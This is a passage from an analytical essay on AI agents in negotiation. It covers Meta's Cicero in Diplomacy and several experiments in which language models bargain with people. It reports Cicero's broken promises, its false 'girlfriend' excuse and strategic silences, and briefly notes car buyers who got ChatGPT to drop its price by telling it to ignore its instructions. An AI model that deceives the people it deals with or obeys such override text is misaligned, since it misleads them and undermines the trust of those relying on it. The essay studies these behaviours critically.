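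Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, argued that these claims were false. (Park and colleagues published the paper in the journal *Patterns* in 2024.) They read transcripts of Cicero's games and found what they call premeditated deception, broken deals and outright lies:

- Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised England that it would help if anyone invaded the North Sea. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack.
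- Again as France, it agreed with England to keep an area free of troops, and soon afterwards suggested to Germany that they attack England.
- As Austria, it attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When Russia asked why, Cicero replied that it had expected Russia to make some safe gains in Turkey and then attack Austria.
- After a ten-minute breakdown of its servers, a player asked where it had been, and Cicero said that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

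Meta's team and Park and colleagues disagree partly about what honesty requires. Meta's team counts a message as honest if it matches what Cicero plans to do when it sends the message. Park and colleagues also require Cicero to keep its word. They call a system deceptive if it regularly causes false beliefs in other people as a means to some end other than telling the truth, whether or not it intends to deceive. They leave out intent because nobody can yet say whether AI systems have intentions, and because the harm to the person deceived is the same either way.

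Park and colleagues also read Lewis's claim more broadly than he worded it, as saying that Cicero would never intentionally backstab by attacking its allies. A single attack on an ally would refute that broader claim. But Lewis's explanation was about whether messages match plans, and an agent can send messages that match its plans and still attack an ally later.

This can happen because Cicero replans with every message. Suppose it plays Austria and truthfully tells Russia that it intends to stay out of Galicia, a province on Russia's border. Then Turkey offers to support an attack on Russia, the planner finds that attacking is now worth three percentage points more than keeping the peace, and Cicero changes its orders. Nothing in its design makes it tell Russia. In the Reddit session, Goff said Cicero only ever lied "by accident", because it meant each message when it sent it and then changed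 its plan. Wongkamjan and colleagues would call this a broken commitment, not a lie.

Cicero can mislead other players systematically without ever deciding to deceive them. It breaks a promise when its planner predicts enough gain from doing so, and the promise itself can create that gain. If Cicero is playing Austria and Russia believes its assurance, Russia is more likely to leave its border undefended. The planner predicts this and rates an attack more highly than it did before the promise. The result can be a pattern of reassurance followed by attack. This fits Park and colleagues' definition of deception, since the false beliefs are useful to Cicero and not just random errors.

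The filter that stops Cicero from leaking its plans has a similar effect. Bakhtin and colleagues compare its purpose to rock-paper-scissors, where a player should not announce that she is about to play rock. Brown also acknowledged that Cicero might withhold details of its plans from someone it was going to attack. An agent that chooses among true messages by their effect on the listener can mislead, even though most people would not call silence a lie.

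The North Sea case is harder for Meta to explain. Cicero had discussed the attack with Germany before it promised to protect England, so, as Park and colleagues point out, it can't simply have changed its plan afterwards. Cicero plans only the current turn's moves, so one guess is that the attack was at least a turn away, and the promise to England fitted the current orders while contradicting what Cicero had agreed with Germany. Cicero's planner also had no way to represent a promise to help *if* someone invades, because such a promise is not a move. Cicero's plan when it wrote to England would help to settle the matter, but Park and colleagues argued from the messages.

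On this explanation, Cicero made England a promise that no plan supported, which is bad in itself. But the explanation does not support the stronger claim by Park and colleagues that Cicero planned in advance to build a fake alliance, since the planner does not look that far ahead. Cicero's reply to Russia is also not good evidence of why it attacked, because the language model wrote a plausible reason, as a person would have done, without access to the planner's calculations.

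The essay *We need to talk about Cicero* offers a third view, that Cicero exploited a loosely written rule against backstabbing. The rule was loose, because Meta never made clear how long a message had to stay true. But Cicero didn't need to find a loophole, because its developers built it to revise its plans after sending messages, which led to the broken promises.

Meta's team also had experts check 1,013 messages that an early version of Cicero had sent in five games against people, and they found 20 that contradicted Cicero's own plan. The filter for such messages misses about a third of them, so at that rate a game with 130 messages would still contain about one that was false when Cicero sent it. This is a rough estimate, since a later version played in the league, but it fits the word "largely" in the team's description better than it fits "fundamentally honest".

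The transcripts cannot show how often Cicero misled people, because Park and colleagues picked out examples and did not count how many promises it kept. Wongkamjan and colleagues later counted kept promises for both Cicero and human players.

The girlfriend message was plainly false. It probably came from the language model copying excuses that people make in online games. Cicero's developers knew it did this and had blocked roughly 100 words and phrases to prevent it, including "timezone" and "internet", but this message got through. Park and colleagues suggest that the message may have helped Cicero by making the other player more confident that they were dealing with a human. That is plausible, although Cicero's planner could not have chosen the message for that reason.

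## What changed when players knew that Cicero was in the game?

Wongkamjan and colleagues studied 24 games whose players, unlike those in the 2022 league, knew from the start that they would face a machine. These players lied to Cicero more than to one another and trusted it less, but it still beat most of them. Cicero won 20 of the games, though its advantage was smaller than that suggests because it also held most of the seats.

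### How the games worked

The researchers recruited players from Diplomacy forums and paid them at least $70 for a game of about three hours. Each game had two to four human players, and copies of Cicero filled the remaining seats. Over the 24 games, people held 69 seats and Cicero held 99. Players had ten minutes to talk each turn, twice as long as in the league, and games usually ended after 14 turns.

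To compare what players wrote with what they ordered, the team needed to extract moves from messages. Annotators translated 8,878 pieces of Diplomacy conversation into Abstract Meaning Representation, a notation that records who does what to whom. The team then trained a program, called a parser, to do the same for new messages. This is hard because players leave so much unsaid. A player who writes "I will support you there" expects the reader to work out from the board which unit and where. About half of the annotated pieces mentioned no move, and only 598 gave full details of one. On a 0 to 100 scale of agreement with the annotators, the parser scored 66.6, up from 22.8 before training on Diplomacy. Its mistakes affect the results on broken promises and persuasion below.

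### Could people tell which players were machines?

Players guessed throughout the game which of their opponents were machines. Wongkamjan and colleagues scored the guesses with an F-score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of accused players who were Cicero) and recall (the share of Ciceros that the player accused). The average rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 at the end. People playing against Cicero for the first time reached 0.77, and those who had met it before scored higher.

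The researchers conclude that people can identify Cicero reliably, though not perfectly. But the players' final F-score of 0.81 doesn't show that they could tell the machines from the people, because most opponents were Ciceros. In a game with three people, each of them faces two people and four Ciceros, so a player who accuses all six opponents has a precision of 4/6 and a recall of 1, for an F-score of 0.80. Over all 24 games, this strategy would score between 0.76 and 0.81, depending on how the people were spread across the games. The players' guesses did improve, from an earlier score of 0.58, but part of the improvement may have come from realising that most of their opponents were Ciceros.

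In 42 survey responses from players, 29% agreed that they could identify all the AIs, 33% disagreed and the rest were neutral. The way players treated Cicero is better evidence that they noticed something.

### Lying to Cicero and suspecting it

Players marked 5.3% of their messages to Cicero as lies (273 of 5,151), compared with 2.0% of their messages to other people (45 of 2,276). They therefore lied to Cicero between two and three times as often as they lied to each other. Wongkamjan and colleagues get 3.7% and 0.6%, a sixfold difference, because they divide both counts of lies by the 7,395 messages that people sent in total. This exaggerates the difference, since players had more Ciceros than people to write to and sent them more than twice as many messages. The two message counts add up to 32 more than the stated total, which is too few to affect the comparison.

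*Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that in twelve earlier games with only human players, people marked 842 of 17,289 messages as lies, or 4.9%. By that standard, people lied to Cicero about as often as they normally lie to each other, and the 2.0% rate between people in the games with Cicero was unusually low. This suggests that people did not become more deceitful towards a machine. People who shared a board with several machines may have seen each other as natural allies, but this is only a guess, because the players and conditions differed between the two sets of games.

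It is also unclear whether the lies were retaliation. The researchers suggest that people lied more to Cicero because they believed it held no grudges. That belief would be roughly correct, since its models were given only the last few turns of conversation, but nobody asked the players for their reasons. USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024), an article from the engineering school of one of the researchers, goes further and reports that people lied more to Cicero once they had recognised it. The published rates can't confirm this, because they are based on who received each message, not on who the sender thought would receive it. The team collected players' guesses during the games, so it could check by comparing lies to suspected machines with lies to everyone else.

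People also suspected Cicero of lying more often than they suspected each other, marking 14.4% of the 6,960 messages they received from Cicero as lies and 7.1% of the 2,276 they received from other people. Most of these suspicions were probably wrong. People told each other 45 lies. The recipients flagged 162 messages, including five of the lies, and flagging 162 at random would have caught about three. Experts reviewed 1,868 messages that people had received and judged 12 to be lies. The recipients had flagged 289 of the 1,868, including five of the 12.

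Cicero may have looked dishonest because its messages did not always make sense. Jonathan May, a co-author of the study, told USC Viterbi that what Cicero writes is "not reflective of what it's actually doing". That seems too harsh, because the team counted few cases where Cicero's orders contradicted its messages. But a message can seem false even when Cicero breaks no promise, and players who know a machine is in the game may read any oddity as a trick.

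Attentive opponents could also learn to treat a sudden silence from Cicero as a warning. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on Cicero's development, explains why in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' stories about surprising AI behaviour. When Cicero had decided to attack a player, or to do something else they would dislike, it often stopped writing to them because its filters rejected every honest draft as harmful to its plan. In the next turn it would often apologise for not having seen their message in time. Zijlstra says this excuse worked surprisingly well as long as Cicero didn't use it several times on the same player.

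### A tool for spotting lies

Since people were so bad at catching lies, part of the group tried to build a program that could help them. Wongkamjan and colleagues (2025) used Cicero's own estimates of how good a position is, and looked for offers that were too good to be true. Suppose Austria asks Italy for help and promises a move in return. The program computes three quantities:

- **Bait** is how much Italy would gain by accepting instead of following its own plan, if Austria keeps its promise.
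- **Switch** is how much Italy would lose if it accepts and Austria then breaks the promise.
- **Edge** is how much Austria would gain from breaking the promise if Italy falls for it, compared with making the same attack while Italy follows its own plan.

In an invented example, Italy's expected score is 16% under its own plan, 20% if it accepts and Austria is honest, and 10% if it accepts and Austria attacks. Austria's expected score from attacking is 22% if Italy has accepted and 15% if it hasn't. The bait is 4 points (20 − 16), the switch 10 (20 − 10) and the edge 7 (22 − 15). A classifier uses these three values and the wording of the message to decide whether to raise an alarm.

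In a test on 1,000 messages between people, 80 of them lies, the program caught 19 lies and raised one false alarm. A general language model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, caught 55% of the lies but flagged 45.5% of all messages, which would make its warnings useless in a live game. The program needs a concrete proposal to work with. Of the 61 lies it missed, 41 were messages with no moves it could analyse, for example false assurances of loyalty. The researchers have not yet tested whether the program's warnings help people during a game.

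### Who kept their promises?

Wongkamjan and colleagues used the parser to find broken commitments, counting agreement to another player's proposal as a promise. Their rates are shares of all messages, so they do not measure how often Cicero kept its promises.

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% |
| Person to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% |
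| Cicero to person | 6,960 | 53 | 0.76% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 77 | 0.58% |

On these figures, people broke their word about twice as often as Cicero did, which supports the milder of Meta's claims about Cicero's honesty. But when the team checked the detector against expert judgements on 4,792 messages, it found 20 of the 28 broken commitments and raised 19 false alarms, a precision of 0.51. About half of the cases in the table may therefore be mistakes.

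Some mistakes came from the parser. In one game Italy promised to move if its unit was forced out of Serbia, and the parser read this as a promise to move to Serbia. The parser also sometimes invented a move when a player answered only "Sure". The detector missed other deceptions because they involved no particular move, as when a person playing Italy falsely told Cicero, playing Turkey, that they were open to an alliance.

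The comparison between people and Cicero would still hold if these errors were equally common for both. The false alarms amount to 0.4% of the honest messages in the expert sample, but the researchers do not break this down by sender. If the detector wrongly flagged 0.9% of people's honest messages and 0.2% of Cicero's, the overall rate would still be about 0.4%, and the difference between people and Cicero would disappear. That is a large imbalance, so people probably did break more promises, but the evidence is weaker than it looks in the table.

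The experts' judgements and the players' own labels also measured different things. People marked 75 of the 1,611 messages sampled from those they had sent as lies. The experts, who compared messages with orders, agreed on only three of these and judged 13 others to be lies that the senders had marked as true. In one of the team's examples, France promised to keep Burgundy clear, marked the message as true, and then moved there. France may have meant the promise when it wrote the message, and Cicero's developers offered the same defence for Cicero.

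### Who persuaded whom?

The team counted a player as persuaded if they ordered a move that someone had suggested and that they had not planned before the talks. This detector did better, with a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.72.

People and Cicero both made suggestions of this kind in about 8% of their messages. People adopted 21.1% of the suggestions they got from other people and 10.9% of those from Cicero. Cicero was harder to persuade, adopting 8.6% of people's suggestions and 7.0% of those from other Ciceros.

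The gap between 21.1% and 10.9% has at least two possible causes. Cicero may have written worse arguments, or people may have ignored its suggestions because they thought it was a machine. Separating the two would require showing players the same messages under different labels. At these rates, Cicero still changed people's moves about 60 times in the 24 games, while people changed each other's about 40 times, because Cicero sent about 205 messages per seat and people sent about 107.

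May also said that Cicero "doesn't significantly react to what other players are saying". The 8.6% shows that it reacts somewhat, and so do the league games, where the talks led it to coordinate more of its support orders. But it reacted much less than people did, which made it a poor target for lies, since a lie helps the liar only if it changes the victim's orders. Its planner, piKL, discounts implausible claims.

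### How large was Cicero's advantage?

Cicero held 99 of the 168 seats, or 59%, so it would have won about 14 of the 24 games if every seat had been equally likely to win. It won 20, which would happen by luck only about once in a hundred such sets of games. Cicero seats won 20% of the time and human seats 6%, compared with 14% if all seats had been equal. Cicero clearly had an advantage, but "won 20 of 24" exaggerates it, because several Ciceros played in every game and a win by any of them counted.

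The average number of supply centres at the end of the game allows a fairer comparison, because some countries are easier to play than others:

| Country | People | Cicero | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 1.0 | 7.9 | 6.9 |
| Turkey | 1.1 | 6.9 | 5.8 |
| Russia | 3.3 | 5.5 | 2.2 |
| Germany | 4.7 | 6.3 | 1.6 |
| England | 2.4 | 3.8 | 1.4 |
| France | 6.7 | 7.7 | 1.0 |
| Italy | 3.9 | 4.1 | 0.2 |

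Cicero did better than people with every country. People played France, the strongest country, in 14 of the 24 games, so the raw number of wins somewhat understates Cicero's advantage in equal positions.

Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that people came close to Cicero with countries that need careful coordination of armies and fleets, such as Italy, and fell behind with countries that need less of it, such as Austria. I would not put much weight on this, because each figure is an average over few games, as few as five for people playing England. The explanation also fits Turkey badly, since Turkey has a long coastline and usually needs both armies and fleets.

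### Does Cicero need to talk in order to win?

To find out how much Cicero's messages contribute, the team ran 180 games in which Cicero played all seven seats. In each game, four randomly chosen copies stayed silent and three could send messages. The messages came in three forms, with 60 games for each:

- **Natural language** was Cicero's normal dialogue.
- **Move information only** let through just the content that the parser could express as game actions.
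- **Random messages** came from old Diplomacy games, matched by country and year, so that they looked like negotiation but had nothing to do with the board.

The researchers then fitted a regression to estimate how much each factor added to the final number of supply centres. Playing France instead of Russia, the middling country, added 2.8 centres (95% interval 2.0 to 3.6). The best form of communication, move information only, added 0.2 centres compared with random messages (−0.5 to 0.9), and ordinary language did no better. The researchers conclude that Cicero's strength comes from its tactics.

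This is good evidence that conversation matters little among copies of Cicero, but I think the comparison with France is unhelpful. A player's country matters a great deal in Diplomacy, so a factor can have a much smaller effect and still be important. If all 34 centres are owned, players end with 4.9 on average, so an effect of 0.9, which is within the interval, would be almost a fifth of that.

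The larger problem is that no people played in these games. Cicero can already predict well what a sensible player will do, so it learns little from another Cicero's messages. People rely on talk more. They adopted each other's suggestions three times as often as Ciceros did, and may ignore or attack a neighbour who says nothing. Meta's own simulations also show that the result depends on the opponents, because Cicero scored considerably higher when it sent more messages to agents that imitate people.

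The team planned a direct test of five to ten games between people and a Cicero limited to move information, but its two follow-up papers addressed other questions. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), which tests general-purpose language models at the game, still cites the 2024 study as showing that Cicero succeeds mainly through strategy, and infers that special training in communication may matter less than people had thought. This remains a plausible guess for games against people, since nobody in the 2024 study played a Cicero that couldn't talk.

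### Why did knowing not help people more?

Stronger tactics are the most likely reason. Players who know that a neighbour is a machine still have to stop its armies, and Cicero calculates moves better than most people do. A follow-up study, *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues, 2024), supports this. It turned Cicero into an adviser called Pholus, which suggested moves and messages to human players. The study covered 12 games in the same format with 41 players, some of whom had never played Diplomacy. Each turn, the researchers randomly gave each player suggested moves, suggested messages, both or neither.

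Players gained the most centres on turns when they received both kinds of advice, and move advice alone helped slightly. Message advice alone was associated with worse results. The effects were small. Players did about 0.05 centres worse on turns without advice, which would add up to 0.7 centres over 14 turns. In the five games where novices received both kinds of advice, only one player was knocked out before the end, when three or four usually are. These results fit the idea that Cicero's moves are more useful than its messages, though the advice may also have helped novices who didn't know what to do.

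Veterans accepted 6.4% of the suggested moves, compared with 32.6% for novices, and some players complained that the advice was short-sighted about allies. In one game, a player found a diplomatic option that Cicero missed. Playing Italy, they had taken Warsaw from Russia and expected to lose it again. Pholus suggested making excuses to Russia, but the player asked Turkey to support the army in Warsaw and kept the city.

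Cicero won eight of these 12 games. If each of the 41 players filled one seat, it held about half the seats and would have won about six games by chance. Its advantage may have shrunk because people had its help, but 12 games are too few to be sure.

Players can also learn from a stronger opponent, given time. Zijlstra says that he copied some tactics from Diplodocus, Meta's agent for Diplomacy without messages, such as seizing easily defended areas like Scandinavia when under attack instead of holding on to his home centres. This helped him match its results for a long time in one tournament. He was an expert who played Diplodocus repeatedly, and few of Cicero's opponents could do the same. Wongkamjan and colleagues found that returning players were better at identifying Cicero, but did not report whether they were better at beating it.

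If tactics are decisive, people should do better against agents with weaker tactics, and some evidence suggests they do. *Cooperate to Compete* (2026) had people play a conquest game with negotiation from 82 starting positions, and ran language-model agents from the same positions. People won 41.5% of the time and the study's standard agents won 22.0%. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, won 44.6%, a rate statistically indistinguishable from that of the people. As in the Cicero games, people kept their agreements less often than the models did.

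Another possible reason is that there were **too few people to form a coalition**. Three people on a board start with nine or ten of the 34 centres between them and may be too far apart to help each other. England and Turkey, for instance, begin at opposite corners of the map. The low rate of lying between people and their success in persuading each other suggest that some did cooperate. But players agreed in only a third of survey responses that they had been able to make plans with other players.

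I doubt that being outnumbered explains most of the result. Four Ciceros couldn't work as a team because they had no information about which other players were Ciceros, so two or three people who agreed to work together would often have been the largest bloc on the board. The bigger problem for the people was that only one player can win, so each of them had reason to use a reliable machine as an ally against the others. Comparing games with two and four people would help settle this, but the researchers didn't publish that comparison.

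Short turns probably made matters worse for the human players. On average, they sent or received about 17 messages in each ten-minute turn, while also labeling each message, entering their plans and choosing their moves. Cicero can hold six conversations at once and doesn't get tired. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest allowing 15 minutes for the early turns, since inexperienced players may be overwhelmed by the number of messages. People were also worst at telling who was a machine in those turns, when a coalition would have had the most time to work. Gu and colleagues also used ten-minute turns, so neither study measured the effect of longer ones.

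## How do language models fare when they bargain with people?

People who bargain with a language model seem to do about as well as they would against another person, though only a few small experiments have tested this. In a 2026 experiment that used the same rules for both kinds of opponent, people who made the first offer earned about 10% more against a model than against a person, and people who received the first offer earned slightly less.

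Studies of bargaining differ in who faced whom:

- In four studies, people bargained with a model. Schneider, Haag and Chandra Kruse (2023), in *Negotiating with LLMs*, had visitors to a public event buy a car from ChatGPT. Herold, Heller and colleagues (2025), in *Brave new procurement deals*, had people play suppliers who sold to a ChatGPT-based buyer. Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026), in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, had students divide points with GPT-5.4 or with each other. Chen and Huang's *Haggling with a bot* (2026) had people play retailers who negotiated with model suppliers.
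- In one study, people bargained only with other people, but the screen labelled some of them as AI. This was Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*.
- In two studies, people and models played the same game separately. These are the chip-trading game of Qian and colleagues and the house sale in *LLM Rationalis?*.

### Measuring who got the better deal

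As in the rice example, *b* is the buyer's limit, *s* the seller's and *p* the price. Dividing the seller's gain by the total gain from the deal, or surplus, gives

seller's share of the surplus = (*p* − *s*) / (*b* − *s*)

and the buyer gets the rest. In the house sale, where the limits are $225,000 and $235,000, a price of $228,500 gives the seller 3,500/10,000, or 35% of the surplus. A share below zero or above 100% means that somebody went past their own limit.

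The share of the surplus counts only completed deals. A seller who takes 80% of the surplus in each deal but loses half of her buyers averages 40% across all buyers, less than the 50% that a seller gets by splitting it evenly and always closing.

### Selling the same house

The human results in *LLM Rationalis?* come from *Language of Bargaining* (2023), an experiment in which anonymous pairs negotiated the price of a house. In one version, 356 people talked aloud, and in another, 460 could only exchange numbers. The average price was $229,800 with talk and $229,900 without it, so talking made almost no difference to how people divided the surplus.

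*LLM Rationalis?* gave similar instructions to four OpenAI models and ran 100 negotiations per model, with the same model playing buyer and seller. Both sides knew the asking price of $240,000 and the recent prices of similar houses, but not each other's limit. These are the median results when the negotiators could use ordinary language:

| Buyer and seller | Median price | Seller's share |
|---|---|---|
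| People | $230,000 | 50% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $228,500 | 35% |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | 13% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | $225,000 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | 0% |

Three of the models often revealed their reservation price early when they played the seller, although their instructions forbade it. A buyer who learns that the seller will take $225,000 has no reason to pay more.

The paper also reports that people opened near the middle of the zone, while every model buyer opened at $225,000, the seller's floor. A buyer who gets that price has done as well as possible, because no seller in this game can go lower. The weak play was therefore on the seller's side, although the paper treats the low opening as a failure by model buyers to assert their value.

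The reported human openings, $230,500 for buyers and $229,500 for sellers, are the middle levels of S-shaped curves that the researchers fitted to each negotiator's offers, not actual first offers. A buyer who opened above the seller's first price would have a deal at once. It is safer to conclude that people's offers centred on the middle of the zone and model buyers' offers on its floor.

The researchers then varied the two models' bargaining power by changing how much time each had and what it could fall back on if the talks failed. A seller with little time and a poor fallback should get a lower price than one in a strong position. GPT-4.1-nano's median price was $235,000 in both cases, and o4-mini's was higher when the seller was weak ($235,000) than when the seller was strong ($226,300). These results show that the models ignored their circumstances, but no people played these versions,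 so we can't tell how much better people would have done.

*LLM Rationalis?* concludes that better models do not negotiate better, but the evidence is weak because it tested four small models from one company, all more than a year old. The comparison with people is also inexact, because the people who used language spoke while the models wrote.

### Trading chips

Qian and colleagues made a closer comparison by replaying their human participants' 144 games with groups of GPT-4o, groups of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and groups of a program written for the game. People and models made proposals in the same format, three per player in each game.

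Players gain by trading because they value the chips differently. For example, a blue chip might be worth 20 cents to one player and 90 cents to another, while a green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone. If the first player trades a blue chip for the second player's green chip, the first gains 30 cents and the second gains 40. The researchers calculated the largest total gain that any set of trades could produce without leaving any player worse off, and scored each group by how much of that gain it achieved.

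Human groups reached 54% to 69% of the maximum, depending on the number of chip colours, and GPT-4o did about as well. In the three-colour version, GPT-4o reached 62% and people 59%. Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 42% to 45%.

The specially written program did best, at 74% to 80%. It is a Bayesian agent, which estimates what chips might be worth to the other players and updates the probabilities as it learns more. If it offers three blue chips for two green ones and another player accepts, that player must value three blue chips at more than $1, so the program rules out values below 33 cents for blue. It then proposes the trade with the best combination of gain to itself and chance of acceptance. Its proposals were greedy and often failed, but it played against copies of itself, which accept any trade that leaves them better off. People sometimes refuse a profitable trade because it seems unfair,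 so the program might do worse against them.

GPT-4o and the human groups reached similar totals in different ways. People mostly proposed swaps of roughly equal numbers of chips that left them with a gain, and the other players turned down many of these offers. GPT-4o often offered more chips than it asked for, sometimes five for one, and proposed trades that would have lost it money more often than people did. Other copies of the model usually accepted its offers.

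A group's total doesn't show that a model is too generous, because another player in the group receives whatever the model gives away. If the model made the same offers to people, it would lose and they would gain.

The models' readiness to trade also had a downside within their own groups, because a player who gives up chips early may not have them when a better offer comes. In one of the researchers' examples, a player who valued blue chips at 30 cents and red ones at 10 cents swapped nine red for nine blue and gained $1.80. On the next turn someone offered ten blue for ten red, a trade that would have gained the player $2, but the player had only one red chip left. GPT-4o often got into this position.

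Asking the models to draft several proposals and choose the best did little to improve their results. Both models date from May 2024. The researchers also tried o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but neither could reliably propose valid trades.

Vaccaro and Curhan (2026), in *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, describe a similar result from supply-chain bargaining. In *Talking terms* (2026), Kirshner and colleagues found that models negotiating on their own behaved much like people but were more likely to reach a deal.

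Qian and colleagues suggest that people who recognise such an accommodating opponent may bargain harder. Testing that requires having people negotiate with models.

### Buying a car from ChatGPT

Schneider and colleagues ran 41 negotiations over the price of a car at a public event in central Europe in 2023. They told participants that the seller was ChatGPT (3.5 Turbo), that similar cars sold for between $10,000 and $50,000, and that they should aim for the lowest price. The model, instructed to maximise the price and negotiate hard, opened at $45,000.

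About 60% of the negotiations ended in a deal. In about 20% the participant walked away, and in about 20% the two sides agreed not to trade. The average price was $21,700, with a standard deviation of $11,300. About a quarter of the participants failed to get below $30,000, and about a tenth paid less than $10,000. If the price range is treated as the bargaining zone, the model's average share was (21,700 − 10,000)/40,000, or about 29%. This is a rough figure because the researchers gave neither side a reservation price.

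The model often responded badly to the buyers. It usually made small concessions and suggested meeting in the middle. One buyer offered $9,000, then $20,000, then $15,000. The model answered with $40,000, $35,000 and $30,000, and described the drop from $20,000 to $15,000 as a step in the right direction. It lowered its price by $5,000 whether the buyer's offer had gone up or down, so the buyer had little reason to offer more.

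With other buyers the model was too stubborn. It told one person who had offered $20,000 that $40,000 was its final price, and repeated this until the talks ended. Buyers often left after two or more such refusals, though the car might be worth $10,000, which left plenty of room for a deal. Twice the model raised its price for no apparent reason, once asking for $43,500 just after a buyer had turned down $42,000.

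Some buyers got very low prices by inventing defects in the car or telling the model to ignore its instructions. In pre-testing, one participant got the car and a promise that the seller would pay them $379.17.

The researchers talked informally with about half of the participants afterwards. Most said the conversation felt natural, though some thought the model would believe anything. Among those who walked away, some were frustrated by the lack of concessions, while others were happy with the price offered but thought it could still fall.

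The study had no human sellers for comparison, and in about a quarter of the negotiations two people bargained together while bystanders watched. It is mainly useful as a record of how an early model behaved when many different people tried to get it to lower its price.

### Dividing points with GPT-5.4

Fu and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment at the University of Osaka in March 2026, with 78 students in three groups of 26. Students in one group bargained with each other. Those in the other two bargained with GPT-5.4, and the researchers told them which model it was. In one of these two groups, nobody received the model's earnings, while in the other the earnings could affect what another participant was paid.

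In each of ten rounds, two players divided 100 points. The first player proposed a split, and the second could accept it or make a counteroffer. The first player could then accept the counteroffer or make a final proposal. If the second player refused that proposal, both got nothing. Each extra stage multiplied the first player's points by 0.6 and the second player's by 0.4.

Working backwards shows what players who cared only about points would do:

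1. At the final stage, the second player should accept almost anything, so the first player can take nearly all 100 points.
2. One stage earlier, the prospect of those 100 points is worth 60 to the first player. The second player therefore has to offer 60 and can keep 40.
3. At the start, the prospect of those 40 points is worth 0.4 × 40 = 16 to the second player. An opening offer of 16 should therefore be enough, and the first player keeps 84.

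On average, people offered 41.7 points to other people and 38.2 to GPT-5.4. They proposed an even split to another person in 27 of 130 rounds, but to the model in only 9 of 130. GPT-5.4 offered exactly 40 points in 128 of its 130 opening offers when nobody benefited from its earnings.

People's average earnings per round, after the cost of delay, depended on their role and opponent:

| Person's role | Against a person | Against GPT-5.4 | Against GPT-5.4, whose earnings could go to a person |
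|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the first offer | 51.4 | 56.3 | 55.7 |
| Receives the first offer | 38.0 | 36.7 | 40.2 |

People who moved first earned more against the model than against other people, partly because they offered it less. Their talks with it also failed less often. In the group where nobody benefited from the model's earnings, 5 of the 260 rounds ended with nothing for either side, compared with 11 of the 130 rounds between people. People in that group accepted 112 of the model's 130 opening offers, and it kept 60 points in nearly all of them, so it earned about 52 points a round when it moved first. People who moved first earned close to that against each other and about 4 points more against the model.

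GPT-5.4 was less sensible when it received an offer. It turned down 20 of the 130 openings in the same group. On average, it then proposed that the person take 58 points and that it keep 42, which were worth only 0.4 × 42, or about 17, after the delay. In all 20 cases, its counteroffer was worth less to it than the offer it had just refused. If a person offered it 30 points, for example, refusing and making this counteroffer would cut its own earnings from 30 to 17 and the person's from 70 to 35.

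People also asked for less than they had refused, in 11 of 15 cases against other people and in all 18 cases against the model. Fu and colleagues interpret people's costly refusals as punishment for unfair offers. The model may be copying this human habit or may just be doing bad arithmetic, and we can't tell which from its choices alone.

#### Who adapted?

Over the ten rounds, people in all three groups gradually lowered their opening offers, and those who faced the model accepted almost all of its low offers by the later rounds. GPT-5.4 kept offering 40. Its prompt contained only the history of the current round, so it could respond to a refusal within a round but not learn from earlier rounds.

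People were no more likely to punish the model than each other. They accepted 86% of offers below 50 points from the model and 85% from other people. In the last five rounds, they were more willing to accept such offers from the model. In a survey afterwards, people who had faced the model reported less anger and disappointment and were less likely to say they had retaliated against unfair offers. They were slightly more likely to say they had tried to find the lowest offer their opponent would accept, though this difference was only marginally significant.

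In another experiment, by contrast, people playing a repeated take-it-or-leave-it game refused unfavourable offers from an AI more often than similar offers from other people (Borthakur et al., 2025, cited in Fu et al.). One possible reason the findings differ is that an opening offer of 40 out of 100 is only mildly unfair.

The Osaka results are also less certain than the number of rounds suggests, because each group had only 26 people and some of the statistical tests treat each person's several decisions as independent.

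### Contracts between firms

In Chen and Huang's experiment, human retailers bargained with model suppliers over a wholesale price and a quantity. According to Fu and colleagues, the results resembled those of bargaining between people in most conditions. The model suppliers got higher prices only when retailers bore the inventory risk (the loss on unsold stock) and the two sides could exchange nothing but structured offers. This may be because retailers who can talk can use the risk to argue for a lower price.

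In the experiments by Herold and colleagues, the model was the buyer and people were the suppliers. Two experiments used business students and one used professional negotiators. The researchers instructed the model to be either competitive or collaborative. The competitive version got larger discounts and better payment terms, and finished sooner.

Suppliers trusted the collaborative version more than the competitive one, were more satisfied with the outcome and were more eager to deal with it again. Those who faced the competitive version adopted its style and used more insistent and intimidating language. The results did not differ significantly between routine items and items that are hard to obtain.

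A firm that bargains with a supplier only once might therefore prefer the competitive chatbot, but a firm that needs the supplier again next year might lose more than it gains from using it. The experiments measured whether suppliers wanted to deal with the chatbot again, which is weaker evidence than whether they came back or asked for a higher price next time.

### The cost of looking like a machine

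An AI opponent may do worse than a person because it bargains badly or because people treat it differently. Godazgar and colleagues isolated the second effect with an experiment in which every player was human. They recruited 2,234 people to play in groups of three. In each of ten rounds, at least two of the three players had to agree on how to divide 12 points. The screen labelled each opponent as Human or AI, and players did not know their own label.

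In groups with both labels, players labelled AI earned about 18% less. In the first proposal of a round, players labelled Human who faced one opponent with each label offered 3.3 points to the one labelled Human and 2.4 to the one labelled AI. Players labelled AI also favoured opponents labelled Human.

Players labelled AI joined 83.5% of the final agreements and earned £0.873 on average when they did. Players labelled Human joined 88.2% and earned £0.996. Multiplying each pair gives averages of £0.729 and £0.878 per round, a gap of about £0.15. This gap has two parts:

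- **Worse terms.** AI players earned £0.123 less when they were part of a deal. The average rate of inclusion was about 86%, so this accounts for about £0.106, or 71% of the gap.
- **Exclusion.** AI players joined 4.7 percentage points fewer deals. Average earnings from a deal were about £0.93, so this accounts for about £0.044, or 29%.

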